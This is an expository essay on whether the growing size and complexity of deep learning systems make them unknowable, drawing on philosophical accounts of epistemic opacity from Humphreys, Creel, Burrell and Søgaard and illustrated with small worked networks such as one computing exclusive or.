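# Whether Growing Complexity Makes Deep Learning Systems Unknowable

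## The claim, and the machines it is made about

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. To make a program that reads handwriting, an engineer sets up an artificial neural network, which is a long formula full of adjustable numbers, and runs a procedure that adjusts the numbers until the formula gives good answers on thousands or millions of samples. The engineer does not write rules for telling a 3 from an 8 or choose the numbers by hand. Engineers call these numbers parameters, or weights, and the largest networks have hundreds of billions of them. Chatbots, translation services, image generators and speech recognisers are all built this way.

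Many writers conclude from this that people do not know how these systems work, or soon will not, or cannot. The sociologist David Beer, for example, expects people to understand AI less and less. Whether such statements are true depends on which of several claims the writer means and on what kind of machine a neural network is.

### Three claims

One claim is that people do not now know how large networks work. Another is that networks become harder to know as they grow. The most sweeping is that no human could ever know how they work, whatever the method and however long they had.

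Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, defends some version of all three within a few pages. Gyges holds that people understand the mathematics of a network, the training procedure and the goal of the training, because somebody had to write each of these down as code, but that they do not understand the trained network "in any deep way". Gyges predicts that as systems become more advanced, finding out why and how they do things will get harder, and in some cases will be impossible. The reason given is that a system with nothing wasted has no correct explanation shorter than itself, and the system is too large for anyone to take in. The step from "harder" to "impossible" depends on the system having nothing wasted, and Gyges gives no evidence that any actual network meets that condition. It also depends on a strict view of explanation, on which leaving something out makes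 an explanation wrong.

The three claims need different evidence. A list of what researchers can and cannot explain today would settle the claim about the present, though next year's results could change the answer. Testing the claim about the trend requires comparing small and large networks using the same methods and a common measure of success. Showing that understanding is impossible requires an argument that covers methods nobody has invented yet, and a long run of failures is not enough. Understanding could also get harder every year and remain possible. Even if nobody understands today's models, larger ones might be easier to understand if the extra capacity let them store what they have learned in a more orderly way.

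A network is unknowable in practice if present methods, time and computing power are not enough to find out how it works. It is unknowable in principle if no method would ever be enough. Philosophers call both opacity, a term they define in several ways.

### A network with nine numbers

A neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, named after the nerve cells that inspired them. A unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results plus another adjustable number called the bias (or offset), and passes the sum through an activation function. The textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* discusses three popular activation functions. The sigmoid squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the tanh squashes it into the range from −1 to 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged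 (max(0, z)). Kang's lecture slides, *L2 deep feedforward networks*, give ReLU as the default. Without an activation function, extra layers would achieve nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum.

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer processes the output of the one before. The layers between input and output are called "hidden layers", though anyone who has the network can print out their values.

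The function "exclusive or", or XOR, takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. A single unit that turns on when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero cannot compute XOR. To do so, it would have to stay off when both inputs are off, so b would be zero or less. It would also have to turn on when either input is on alone, so w1 + b and w2 + b would both be above zero, and so would their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b. Subtracting b from that sum cannot lower it, because b is zero or less, so w1 + w2 + b would also be above zero. But that is the unit's value when both inputs are on, so the unit would turn on when it should stay off.

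One hidden layer removes the obstacle. The course notes *Breaking Through* describe the hidden units as moving the inputs into new coordinates, in which a simple sum can separate the cases. A well-known solution comes from *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning*, and Kang works through the same numbers:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

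y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This network has nine parameters. Four weights of 1 link the two inputs to the two hidden units, the hidden units have offsets of 0 and −1, and the output has weights of 1 and −2 and an offset of 0. In order, the parameters are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0. Anyone who has this list and the wiring can work out the output for any input by hand. But few people would see from the list what the network is for or why it succeeds.

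One explanation of the network is that the first hidden unit counts how many inputs are on, and the second, h2, stays at zero unless both are on. The output is the count, minus 2 when both inputs are on, which brings it to zero. A reader can also use this explanation to predict what would happen if someone changed the network. For example, removing h2 would leave a plain counter.

The engineers who hold the files of a large network have every number in it and can repeat every calculation. For most of what the network does, though, they lack an explanation in words, of the kind that begins "the first hidden unit counts". People outside the company may lack even the numbers, but only because the company keeps them secret, and publishing the file would fix that.

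### How training sets the numbers

A person can choose nine numbers by hand, but for anything larger, engineers use gradient descent. They start with arbitrary weights, run the network on examples, and measure how far its outputs are from the right ones. This measure is called the loss. For each weight, they use calculus to find the slope, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. They then move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat the process with the new weights.

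Suppose every number in the network above is right except the last weight, v, which carries h2 to the output and is −1 instead of −2. Three of the four input combinations still give correct answers, because h2 is zero for them. When both inputs are on, the output is 2 + v, which is 1, and the target is 0. The squared error is (2 + v)² = 1, and its slope with respect to v is 2(2 + v) = 2. Moving v against the slope by a tenth of that amount changes it to −1.2, which lowers the output to 0.8 and the squared error to 0.64. The next step takes v to −1.36, and further steps bring it arbitrarily close to −2. People may afterwards describe the network as counting and cancelling, but neither idea appears in this arithmetic.

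A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, gets its weights in the same way. It is trained mainly to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, across a vast body of text, and further training then turns the predictor into an assistant. Gyges describes gradient descent as a search in which people know what problem they set and that the computer has found some solution, but know very little about what the solution is. Engineers therefore have to reverse-engineer something they made themselves.

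### What there is to know about a network

"How does it work?" can be a question about what a network computes, that is, which outputs go with which inputs. It can be about the steps by which the network gets there, or about why training produced those steps. It can also be about what the network will do with inputs unlike any it has met. An answer to one of these may leave the others open, and a second tiny network makes this plain:

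h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

The second network gives the same four answers as the first by a different method. Each hidden unit responds when one particular input is on without the other, and no unit counts how many inputs are on. Someone who had only the table of inputs and outputs would know what both networks compute on those four cases, but not which method either one uses. The networks can give different outputs on other inputs. When both inputs are 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the second network outputs 0.

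The four examples don't determine which of these two networks training will arrive at, because both fit them perfectly. Kang describes the loss of a neural network as non-convex, which means roughly that it resembles a landscape with many valleys rather than a single bowl, so where the descent ends can depend on the arbitrary starting weights.

In *Information Structure in Mappings*, a doctoral thesis on how neural networks represent information, Conklin (2025) asks any account of these networks to explain at least how their internal representations are structured, how these change over training, how design decisions affect them, and which kinds of structure generalise best to new cases. The claim that nobody understands neural networks can be false for one question and true for another. For example, engineers know exactly what goal they set for a language model, but they know much less about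 the steps by which it writes a particular line of verse.

### What has grown

"Complexity" has as many meanings as "how it works". The two-input network has a modest value on each of them:

| Sense of complexity | In the two-input network |
|---|---|
| Parameter count | 9 |
| Depth, the number of layers a signal passes through | One hidden layer and an output |
| Training data | Four examples at most |
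| Training computation, the arithmetic done to set the weights | A few sums per step |
| Length of the shortest description | "Exactly one input is on" |
| Behaviour over time | None: it answers once and stops |

These measures can give different results. A network with a billion weights, all set to zero, is enormous by parameter count, but one short sentence describes it completely. A language model of fixed size has complicated behaviour over time because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. Gyges points out that when it writes a poem, every word depends on the whole request, the words already written, a small random factor and the network's weights.

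Parameter counts have grown the most visibly. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) trained a network to read digits with 9,760 trainable parameters, according to Conklin. A network from the following year learned something of sentence structure with only 50. Conklin's thesis uses a "small" model of just over a million parameters and language models of up to 12 billion, and cites a 2024 model with more than 400 billion. A person reading out one parameter a second would need under three hours for the 1989 network and more than 12,000 years for the 2024 model.

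Training data has grown too. Karpathy (2022), in *Deep Neural Nets*, revisited the digit reader after 33 years and found that it had been trained on 7,291 greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels. Some models now train on more language than a person would hear in 200 lifetimes, though Conklin notes that they can still struggle with cases outside their data.

Conklin attributes the difficulty of understanding these systems "in no small part" to scale, because larger models represent information as longer lists of numbers, and people have poor intuitions about spaces with thousands of dimensions. This is a sensible reason to expect larger models to be harder to understand, but it is not a measurement of that trend.

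A model's capability need not rise in step with its size. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the company's record of pretraining loss. Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this figure measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. It does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to teach the model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had practically the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to Radar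 Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

Scale still matters. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it. The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov observed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes an outside guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that put Mythos at around 10^27. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), from the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, notes that Anthropic has not said which new algorithms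 brought which gains.

This complicates the claim that networks become harder to know as they grow. If methods account for more of the recent progress than size does, a model could become much more capable and internally more complex with no increase in parameters or training computation. A study that compared only large models with small ones would miss that change.

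## What it means to call a system opaque

Engineers can print out every weight in a network they have trained, yet many still call it opaque. AI3SD's *Interpreting opacity*, a talk in the University of Southampton's repository, starts from this puzzle: people know everything that goes on inside an artificial neural network, but leading designers describe such networks as in some sense uninterpretable. Part of the answer is that "opaque" has several meanings. The most influential definition comes from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, who developed it for computer simulations, which calculate step by step how a modelled system, such as the climate, changes over time.

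### Humphreys's definitions

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) treats epistemic opacity, or opacity to knowledge, as a relation between a process, an agent and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at time t if and only if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if X could not know all of those elements, "given the nature of X".

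One unknown element is therefore enough to make a process opaque. A process can also be essentially opaque to people who could learn any one of its elements but could never know them all, just as a reader can open any book in a national library but cannot read the whole collection. Humphreys considers most simulations essentially opaque because their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. The definitions, however, mention only knowledge of elements, not understanding.

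### A calculator, a climate model and a network

A person who types 4,729 × 8,316 into a calculator sees 39,326,364 and none of the steps in between, so the process is opaque to them at that moment. It is not essentially opaque, because they can write out the four partial products (28,374, 47,290, 1,418,700 and 37,832,000) by hand and add them up. The calculator's speed does not change this. Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but a person can understand it immediately afterwards from the code and the log of the run.

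A person who works out the multiplication with a pencil follows the steps of long multiplication as schools teach it, but the chip works in binary and goes through different steps. The person now knows the relevant elements if those are whatever justifies the answer, but not if they are the operations the chip performed.

The same ambiguity matters much more for a climate simulation. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) uses the example of HadCM3, a British Met Office model that couples an atmosphere to an ocean. In one study it projected a 0.44-metre rise in average sea level between 1990 and 2100. Such models can cover 400 years in 30-minute steps, about seven million in all, each with calculations for the whole globe. If every addition in these calculations is a relevant element, the simulation is essentially opaque to any human being.

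But Beisbart doubts that every addition is relevant. If an element is something large, such as the state of the model's climate on a given date, it is clearly relevant, but scientists examine such states in the output, so the simulation isn't opaque to them. If an element is as small as one addition, there are far too many to know, but it isn't obvious that anyone needs to know each one. Humphreys says only that relevance depends on the kind of process. Beisbart argues that letting each person's interests decide what is relevant doesn't help either, because a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who did not care about its elements.

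The nine-parameter network that computes "exclusive or" is not opaque to a reader who has worked through it. A language model with 400 billion parameters is essentially opaque if each multiplication counts as a relevant element. Creel notes that for smaller networks that classify images, someone with the weights and the image could trace every neuron's response through the layers to the final answer. This person would still not know why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each neuron contributed, because the list of steps does not contain that information. If the relevant elements are instead groups of neurons with identifiable functions, whether a human being could know them all depends on how many there are and whether researchers can find them.

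### How much, and to whom

The word "all" sets a very high standard. Hardly any driver or mechanic knows every relevant element of a car engine, but mechanics plainly know more than drivers. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. Beisbart also proposes a graded definition, which brings understanding back in: a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have set it up and applied it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose. Beisbart writes "difficult" rather than "impossible" because opacity defined in terms of impossibility could never be overcome.

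Whether a system is opaque also depends on the agent trying to understand it. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They needed a computer to check more than a thousand configurations. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko held that mathematicians could not survey this proof, since nobody could check it by hand in a reasonable time. Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken had surveyed it, with a computer's help. The proof may thus be essentially opaque to a person working by hand but not to one with a computer. Beisbart, who recounts the dispute, leaves open whether the agent may be a human and a machine working together. This question matters in practice for neural networks, because researchers study them almost entirely with other programs.

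The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) uses "Humphreys opacity" to mean the inability of a decision-maker or other responsible agent to follow the steps of a process in the time available. By this standard, a network can be opaque to a loan officer who must answer an applicant today, even if a research team could work out the reasons for its output in a year. That is a serious problem for the loan officer and the applicant, but it does not support the claim that no one could ever know them.

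### Where the opacity lies

Humphreys's definitions do not distinguish between the reasons for a person's ignorance, but Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on machine learning does. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises her sources of opacity as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. It illustrates secrecy with COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a black box to outsiders because it is proprietary, though its documentation suggests that it is not too complex to understand. Disclosure would remedy opacity caused by secrecy, and teaching people to read code would remedy opacity caused by technical illiteracy.

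Neither would remove the opacity that comes from scale and complexity. In a passage that Creel quotes, Burrell attributes this opacity to a "mismatch" between mathematical optimisation in a very large number of dimensions and the demands of human-scale reasoning. Only this source of opacity could support a claim that networks are unknowable, because someone knows what a company keeps secret.

Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or technical illiteracy and distinguishes three forms of the opacity that troubles even skilled people with full access. A system is functionally transparent to people who know its algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. It is structurally transparent to people who know how the code carries out the algorithm, and run-transparent to people who know what happened when the program ran on particular hardware and data. Opacity is the lack of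 any one of these kinds of transparency.

A system can have one kind of transparency without the others. Programmers wrote every line of the big climate models, but over the years they added patches, or "kludges", that make the models work but have no theoretical basis, and these obscure the algorithm. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and someone who knew only the algorithm and the code would have trouble finding the error. Creel argues that a neural network small enough to trace is structurally transparent in one sense but still functionally opaque, because tracing does not reveal how the learned algorithm produces the right answer. In the nine-parameter network, the weights and wiring are enough to trace the computation, while the algorithm is "count the inputs that are on, and cancel if both are".

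Functional transparency covers two algorithms in machine learning, the procedure that trains the network and the procedure the network ends up with. Florian Boge (2022) draws a similar line between how-opacity, which concerns how a deep network learns, and what-opacity, which concerns what it has learned. (Anders Søgaard's training-opacity and inference-opacity, and the term "learning opacity", divide the ground in related ways.)

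What-opacity has no close counterpart in a climate model, because scientists wrote the model's equations and know which variable stands for temperature. Nobody assigned meanings to the inner values of a trained network. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes a network that sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information in the images. Its developers may know the data, the training procedure and the score without knowing what the network has learned to detect.

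Humphreys also later moved from opaque processes to opaque representations. In a 2017 article, Alvarado and Humphreys called a representation opaque if it does not present a system's states, or the rules that lead from one state to the next, in a form that people can scrutinise, analyse, interpret and understand. In 2021 Humphreys applied the idea to deep networks. As Ratti explains it, people know little about how a network constructs its model of the data, and the model is implicit and distributed, so they have to infer what its parts refer to. A psychiatrist who prepares brain scans for a conventional analysis might pick out the thickness of the cortex, which has an established meaning in the field, but the features that a network constructs from the raw scans may not have one.

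Counting a computation's steps is not enough to tell whether it is opaque, because even a short computation could be in terms that nobody can interpret. But readable terms are not enough for transparency either. In the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, each cell is either on or off, and a simple rule about its neighbours fixes its next state. Anyone can read the states and the rule, but Beisbart observes that people still find it very hard to understand how the outcomes arise. Ratti rejects Humphreys's conclusion that machine learning makes scientists lose control of their own work, arguing that they keep control over other important parts of these systems.

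A growing body of experiments now bears on these philosophical distinctions. *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (Raleigh and Knoks, 2025) cites Burrell, Creel, Boge and Søgaard alongside studies that trace circuits inside language models. These studies are directly relevant to what-opacity because researchers use them to try to identify what a trained network has learned.

An opaque method can still be reliable. Doboszewski and Elder compare machine learning to scientific instruments, which people can show to be trustworthy without knowing how they work. They recommend trusting opaque methods in astronomy where other methods provide independent checks. Emily Sullivan, quoted in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, goes further and says scientists can understand phenomena through a model that isn't transparent.

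### From "essentially opaque" to "unknowable"

Humphreys's stronger definition contains the words "impossible" and "know", so it is easy to slide from "essentially opaque" to "unknowable". In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A large network's output depends on more computational steps than any person could survey in a lifetime.
2. Every one of those steps is epistemically relevant.
3. So no human being can know all the relevant elements, and the network is essentially opaque to human beings.
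4. Nobody can understand a process without knowing all of its relevant elements.
5. So no human being can ever understand how a large network works.

The claim about the number of steps is true of today's large models. But "relevant" has to mean the same thing throughout the argument, and it is hard to find one meaning for which the whole argument holds. If a relevant element is any step that contributes to the output, then every step is relevant, but it is doubtful that understanding the process requires knowing them all. If a relevant element is one that people must know to understand the process, then understanding requires knowing them all by definition, but somebody still has to give a reason, beyond the sheer number of steps, to think that each of the billions of multiplications is such an element.

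A gas is a good test of whether understanding requires a survey. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, and nobody has ever followed them all, but physicists can explain why the air presses on its container. Take a cubic box with sides of length L and a molecule of mass m that moves towards one wall at speed u. It bounces off, crosses the box and comes back, so it hits that wall once every 2L/u seconds. Each hit delivers a momentum of 2mu, which makes the average force mu²/L. Now add up the forces from N molecules and divide by the area of the wall, L². Because the molecules move equally in all three directions, the average of u² is a third of the average squared speed, v². The pressure is therefore

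P = N m v² / (3V)

where V is the volume of the box.

The derivation doesn't include any individual molecule's position, but it still supports conclusions about what happens when conditions change. For example, halving the volume at the same temperature doubles the pressure. Beisbart, following the philosopher Alison Hills, treats such inferences from a changed cause to a changed result as central to understanding why something happened. Physicists therefore understand the gas's pressure even though they can't use the theory to answer every question about the gas's motion, such as where a particular molecule will be in a second.

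No one has surveyed everything that goes on in a computer's operating system, which can run to tens of millions of lines of code and execute billions of instructions a second. Its engineers understand it in parts, such as the part that schedules programs, the part that allocates memory, and the part that keeps track of files. An engineer who works on the file system needs to know what the memory manager is supposed to do, but can usually ignore how it does it. No single person may understand every part in detail, but a team can divide up the parts and explain most failures.

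A person can survey every step of a computation and still not understand it. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who has checked every computation in a simulation. She knows that a variable v was above 1 at a certain step, and that one step earlier v was above 0.8 and two other variables were above 0.1. She may still not grasp that the earlier values are the reason for the later one, or be able to say what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong. Humphreys quotes a similar thought from the physicist Steven Weinberg, that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape" in which nobody could easily recognise turbulence or temperature.

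Defenders of the argument can reply that gases and operating systems are special cases. Physicists have a theory of gases, and the engineers of an operating system have its design documents, but nobody has either for a large trained network. In 1976 the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon denied that programs are black boxes, because people design them and "can open them up and look inside" (quoted as an epigraph in Sudmann's *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence*). But nobody chose the weights of a trained network, so opening it up does not reveal a plan. The theory of gases is also a poor model for a theory of networks. It works because molecules of the same kind are interchangeable and the differences in their motion average out, whereas training adjusts each weight separately, and two weights may have quite different functions.

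This is a good reply to anyone who takes the gas as proof that people will come to understand networks, but it does not show that they never can. Physicists had to find the theory of gases. The human heart has no design document, and its parts are not interchangeable, but physiologists worked out what its valves and chambers do without surveying its cells. Design documents are also less of a guarantee of understanding than the reply implies. Creel describes two standard cosmology software packages, CLASS and CAMB, whose coding errors went unnoticed until scientists compared the two packages' results. The lack of a theory or a plan is evidence that people do not understand large networks now.

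In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) say that the sheer number of weights and connections can make a system opaque in practice. They also call virtually all systems trained on large datasets opaque in principle, meaning that no human being is in a position to understand them. One reason they give is that such a system has determined part of its own program without a person necessarily overseeing the process. Another possible reason, they say, is that the underlying mathematics may not be known "yet". But people may be able to study the result of a process that nobody oversaw, and the missing mathematics may be discovered later. These reasons support the claim that nobody understands such systems at present, but they leave open whether anybody could.

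To conclude that a network is unknowable, the argument would also need the premise that there is no shorter account of it. In a 2004 book, Humphreys described processes of this kind, in which many parts act at once and their interaction "is its own simplest description" (quoted by Creel). Gyges assumes something similar in speaking of a system with nothing wasted. If a trained network were like that, no explanation could replace the full list of steps. But a large number of steps does not show that a network is like that, since the billion-weight network with every weight at zero also has a large number of steps.

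Two critics, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, suggested that mathematicians might one day introduce new functions that solve a simulation's equations exactly. Humphreys answered that the opacity of the relation between the model and its application would then disappear.

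## Whether size alone makes a network opaque

Researchers often blame the opacity of neural networks on their size, but networks also differ from readable programs in other ways. They work with continuous numbers and apply nonlinear activation functions to them. Nobody assigns a meaning to their hidden units, and training adjusts their weights a few examples at a time. Anders Søgaard examines each of these properties in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* and asks which would be enough to make a model opaque.

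### Two definitions and a test

Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque when experts cannot say "upon inspection" why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque when they cannot say upon inspection how, in general, the training data produced its parameters. A doctor can explain a cancer diagnosis in two corresponding ways, by pointing to a patch on the x-ray or by saying that the symptoms are the same as those of earlier patients who had cancer.

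Søgaard looks for causes of opacity by taking a model that everyone agrees is transparent, adding one property, and checking whether the model becomes opaque. The more obvious test, removing a property from an opaque network to see whether it becomes transparent, fails if there is more than one cause. A book may be hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, and shortening the sentences will not make it easy.

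Two simple models, decision trees and Naive Bayes, serve as starting points. A decision tree is a set of nested if-then questions. One of Søgaard's examples outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders, which is "exclusive or" applied to colour and shape. Naive Bayes weighs each piece of evidence separately. To classify a film review, it might start with even odds that the review is positive and multiply them by a factor for each word. If "moving" is three times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, its factor is 3. If "dull" is four times as common in negative reviews, its factor is 1/4. The odds that a review with both words is positive are then 3 to 4, or about a 43 per cent chance.

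### Adding size

No reader could follow a decision tree with a million nested questions, so it is inference-opaque by Søgaard's definition. Many machine learning researchers would object to calling a Naive Bayes model with a million parameters inference-opaque, because each word counts separately and a reader could go through them one at a time. Søgaard answers that some problems have no solution that relies on only a few inputs. A 50-word review might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a 100-word review eight and four. One could crudely explain the second classification by saying that the eight positive words outweigh the four negative ones, but longer reviews soon contain more relevant words than anyone can hold in short-term memory.

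Size also makes it hard to tell whether two networks compute the same thing. Reordering a layer's hidden units doesn't change the output as long as each unit keeps its own weights and offset, so a layer of ten hidden units has 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Søgaard writes that a layer with n parameters has n! equivalent orderings of its weights, but this count is right for hidden units, not for weights. In the nine-parameter network for "exclusive or", swapping h1 and h2 together with all their weights changes nothing, but swapping only the output weights, 1 and −2, would change the output from 1 to −2 when one input is on.

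However, a large model isn't necessarily training-opaque. Even in a model with a million parameters, the factor for "moving" comes from counting how often the word occurs in each kind of review, and anyone can redo the count.

### Adding the other four properties

Continuity, the use of smoothly varying numbers instead of distinct symbols, does not by itself make a model opaque. Small Naive Bayes models use continuous probabilities, and a decision tree that splits on whether someone is older than 15 is easy to read although age is continuous. Engineers therefore cannot make a network transparent merely by rounding its weights to two values.

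Nonlinearity means that the output does not change in fixed proportion to the input. ReLU, the most common activation function, works like a simple tax that starts above a threshold. Søgaard chains two threshold rules together:

f(x) = 3x + 4 if x > 30, and otherwise x

g(x) = 4·f(x) + 3 if f(x) > 15, and otherwise x

When x is 15 or less, neither rule changes it. When x is above 15 but not above 30, only the second rule applies, giving 4x + 3. When x is above 30, the first rule gives 3x + 4, and the second turns this into 4(3x + 4) + 3 = 12x + 19. Inputs of 10, 20 and 40 therefore give 10, 83 and 499. Unlike a ReLU, these rules make the output jump at the thresholds, but a reader traces both in the same way. A long chain of rules would be hard to follow, but Søgaard attributes that difficulty to its length, which is a matter of size.

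Some philosophers say that networks are opaque because their hidden units mean nothing. Søgaard calls reliance on inner quantities with no assigned meaning "instrumentality", and compares a hidden unit to mass, the product of volume and density. A small decision tree that uses mass is still easy to read.

Incrementality means that training updates the parameters a batch at a time, so the order of the data can matter. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and each example moves it halfway to that example's target. If the targets are 1 and then 0, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to 0.25. In the opposite order, it stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. Søgaard considers even a network with two parameters training-opaque, since each parameter may depend on the order of thousands or millions of examples, and engineers usually do not record that order. Some incremental methods are exceptions. ID5R, for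 example, builds the same decision tree whatever the order of the examples.

Training a network in small steps does not affect its inference-opacity, which is how hard it is to understand how the network turns inputs into outputs. By an enormous coincidence, a network's random starting weights could be identical to the weights of a trained network. The two networks would be equally hard to understand, even though one had not been trained on any data.

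| Property added | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the order makes no difference |

Real networks usually have several of these properties at once, and a combination might cause opacity even if no single property does. Søgaard replies that some networks lack nonlinear activation functions and others use binary weights. Online random forests, collections of decision trees that engineers update as data arrive, are incremental and instrumental, yet small ones are transparent. Søgaard found no small model that is inference-opaque and conjectures that none exist, but does not claim to have proved that size is the only cause.

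### How small is small?

The conjecture is hard to test without a definition of "small". Two ReLU units are enough to fold the line from 0 to 1 in half:

t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5)

The output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Passing it through the same fold again gives two peaks, and a third fold gives four. Ten folds use about 70 parameters and give 512 peaks. A person can still explain this network as "fold ten times", because all the folds are alike. If training had given each fold different weights, that explanation would no longer work, even though the output might still rise and fall hundreds of times.

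Søgaard could reply that a chain of ten folds is already large, in which case the parameter count is the wrong measure of size. Søgaard comes close to conceding this in a footnote, noting that depth adds interactions and that some architectures need 1,000,000 parameters to express what others express in 1,000. The folding network suggests that opacity depends on how the parts interact as well as how many there are.

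### What counts as inspection

The finding about size also depends on what "upon inspection" means. If experts may use only their eyes and memory, anything with enough parts is opaque. The finding is then nearly true by definition, and it reflects the limits of human memory more than the nature of networks. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes between inspecting the values of a network's weights, which people can do, and surveying them all, which they cannot.

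If inspection includes using software to search for patterns and test them, size makes a network opaque only where the software fails, and researchers would have to find out by experiment where it does. Søgaard's account of networks fits this reading better, since it treats the number of computations as the only obstacle. In another footnote, Søgaard writes that "in a sense, DNNs [deep neural networks] are not opaque at all".

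### Grouping the parts

Tools help most when they let people replace many parts with a few. A tree that asks twenty yes-or-no questions in a fixed order has 2^20 = 1,048,576 endpoints, and reading one per second would take twelve days. But if the tree outputs 1 when the number of yes answers is odd and 0 otherwise, that rule describes the whole tree. If someone instead set each endpoint by tossing a coin, the tree would be the same size but would almost certainly have no short description. Size alone therefore does not determine whether a person can understand a model, because understanding also depends on whether the model has a pattern and whether anyone has found it.

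The phrase "in general" also matters here. Even if nobody can describe the second tree as a whole, reaching any one endpoint takes only twenty answers.

Grouping also weakens the example of the long film reviews. If all positive words have similar factors, and so do all negative words, then "positive words outnumber negative ones two to one" explains the verdict on a review of any length. That summary is less accurate if the factors vary widely from word to word.

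Designers can divide a model into small parts from the start. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. They suggest that a lender could build one small model for length of credit history and another for past defaults, then combine their results. The complete model may be fairly large, but a reader never has to think about all of it at once.

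The units of a trained network may not fall into such convenient groups. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) points out that artificial neurons often respond to confusing mixtures of features, and that some weights may have no meaning of their own. This is a problem for Søgaard's verdict on instrumentality. Mass is a compound quantity that people already had a name and a use for, whereas a network's hidden units may combine inputs in ways that match no existing concept. Ratti and López Rubio, in *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning*, argue that a model with more components is less intelligible to biologists and therefore explains less. That is reasonable when the components stay separate, but less so when biologists can group them.

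### Fathomable and intelligible models

The philosopher John Zerilli gives nonlinearity a larger role. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, he calls a model fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and intelligible if a person can inspect it, even if only piece by piece. A linear model with thousands of inputs is intelligible but not fathomable, because only practical limits such as working memory keep a person from contemplating the whole model at once. Deep networks are neither fathomable nor intelligible. Zerilli calls them merely tractable, meaning that people can see their calculations but cannot tell from them how the parts contribute to a decision.

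Søgaard's counterexample is a small Naive Bayes model with an extra rule that reports "confident" if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. This model is nonlinear, yet anyone can understand it. Zerilli's own classification has a similar problem, since it counts random forests as intelligible although they are not linear.

Linearity still matters because in a linear model the contribution of one input does not depend on the others, so a reader can study twenty inputs by learning twenty contributions. In a nonlinear function such as "exclusive or", switching one input on raises the output if the other is off and lowers it if the other is on. With twenty yes-or-no inputs that can interact freely, a reader may have to consider more than a million combinations. A small nonlinear model may still be understandable, but nonlinear models can become opaque at a much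 smaller size than linear ones.

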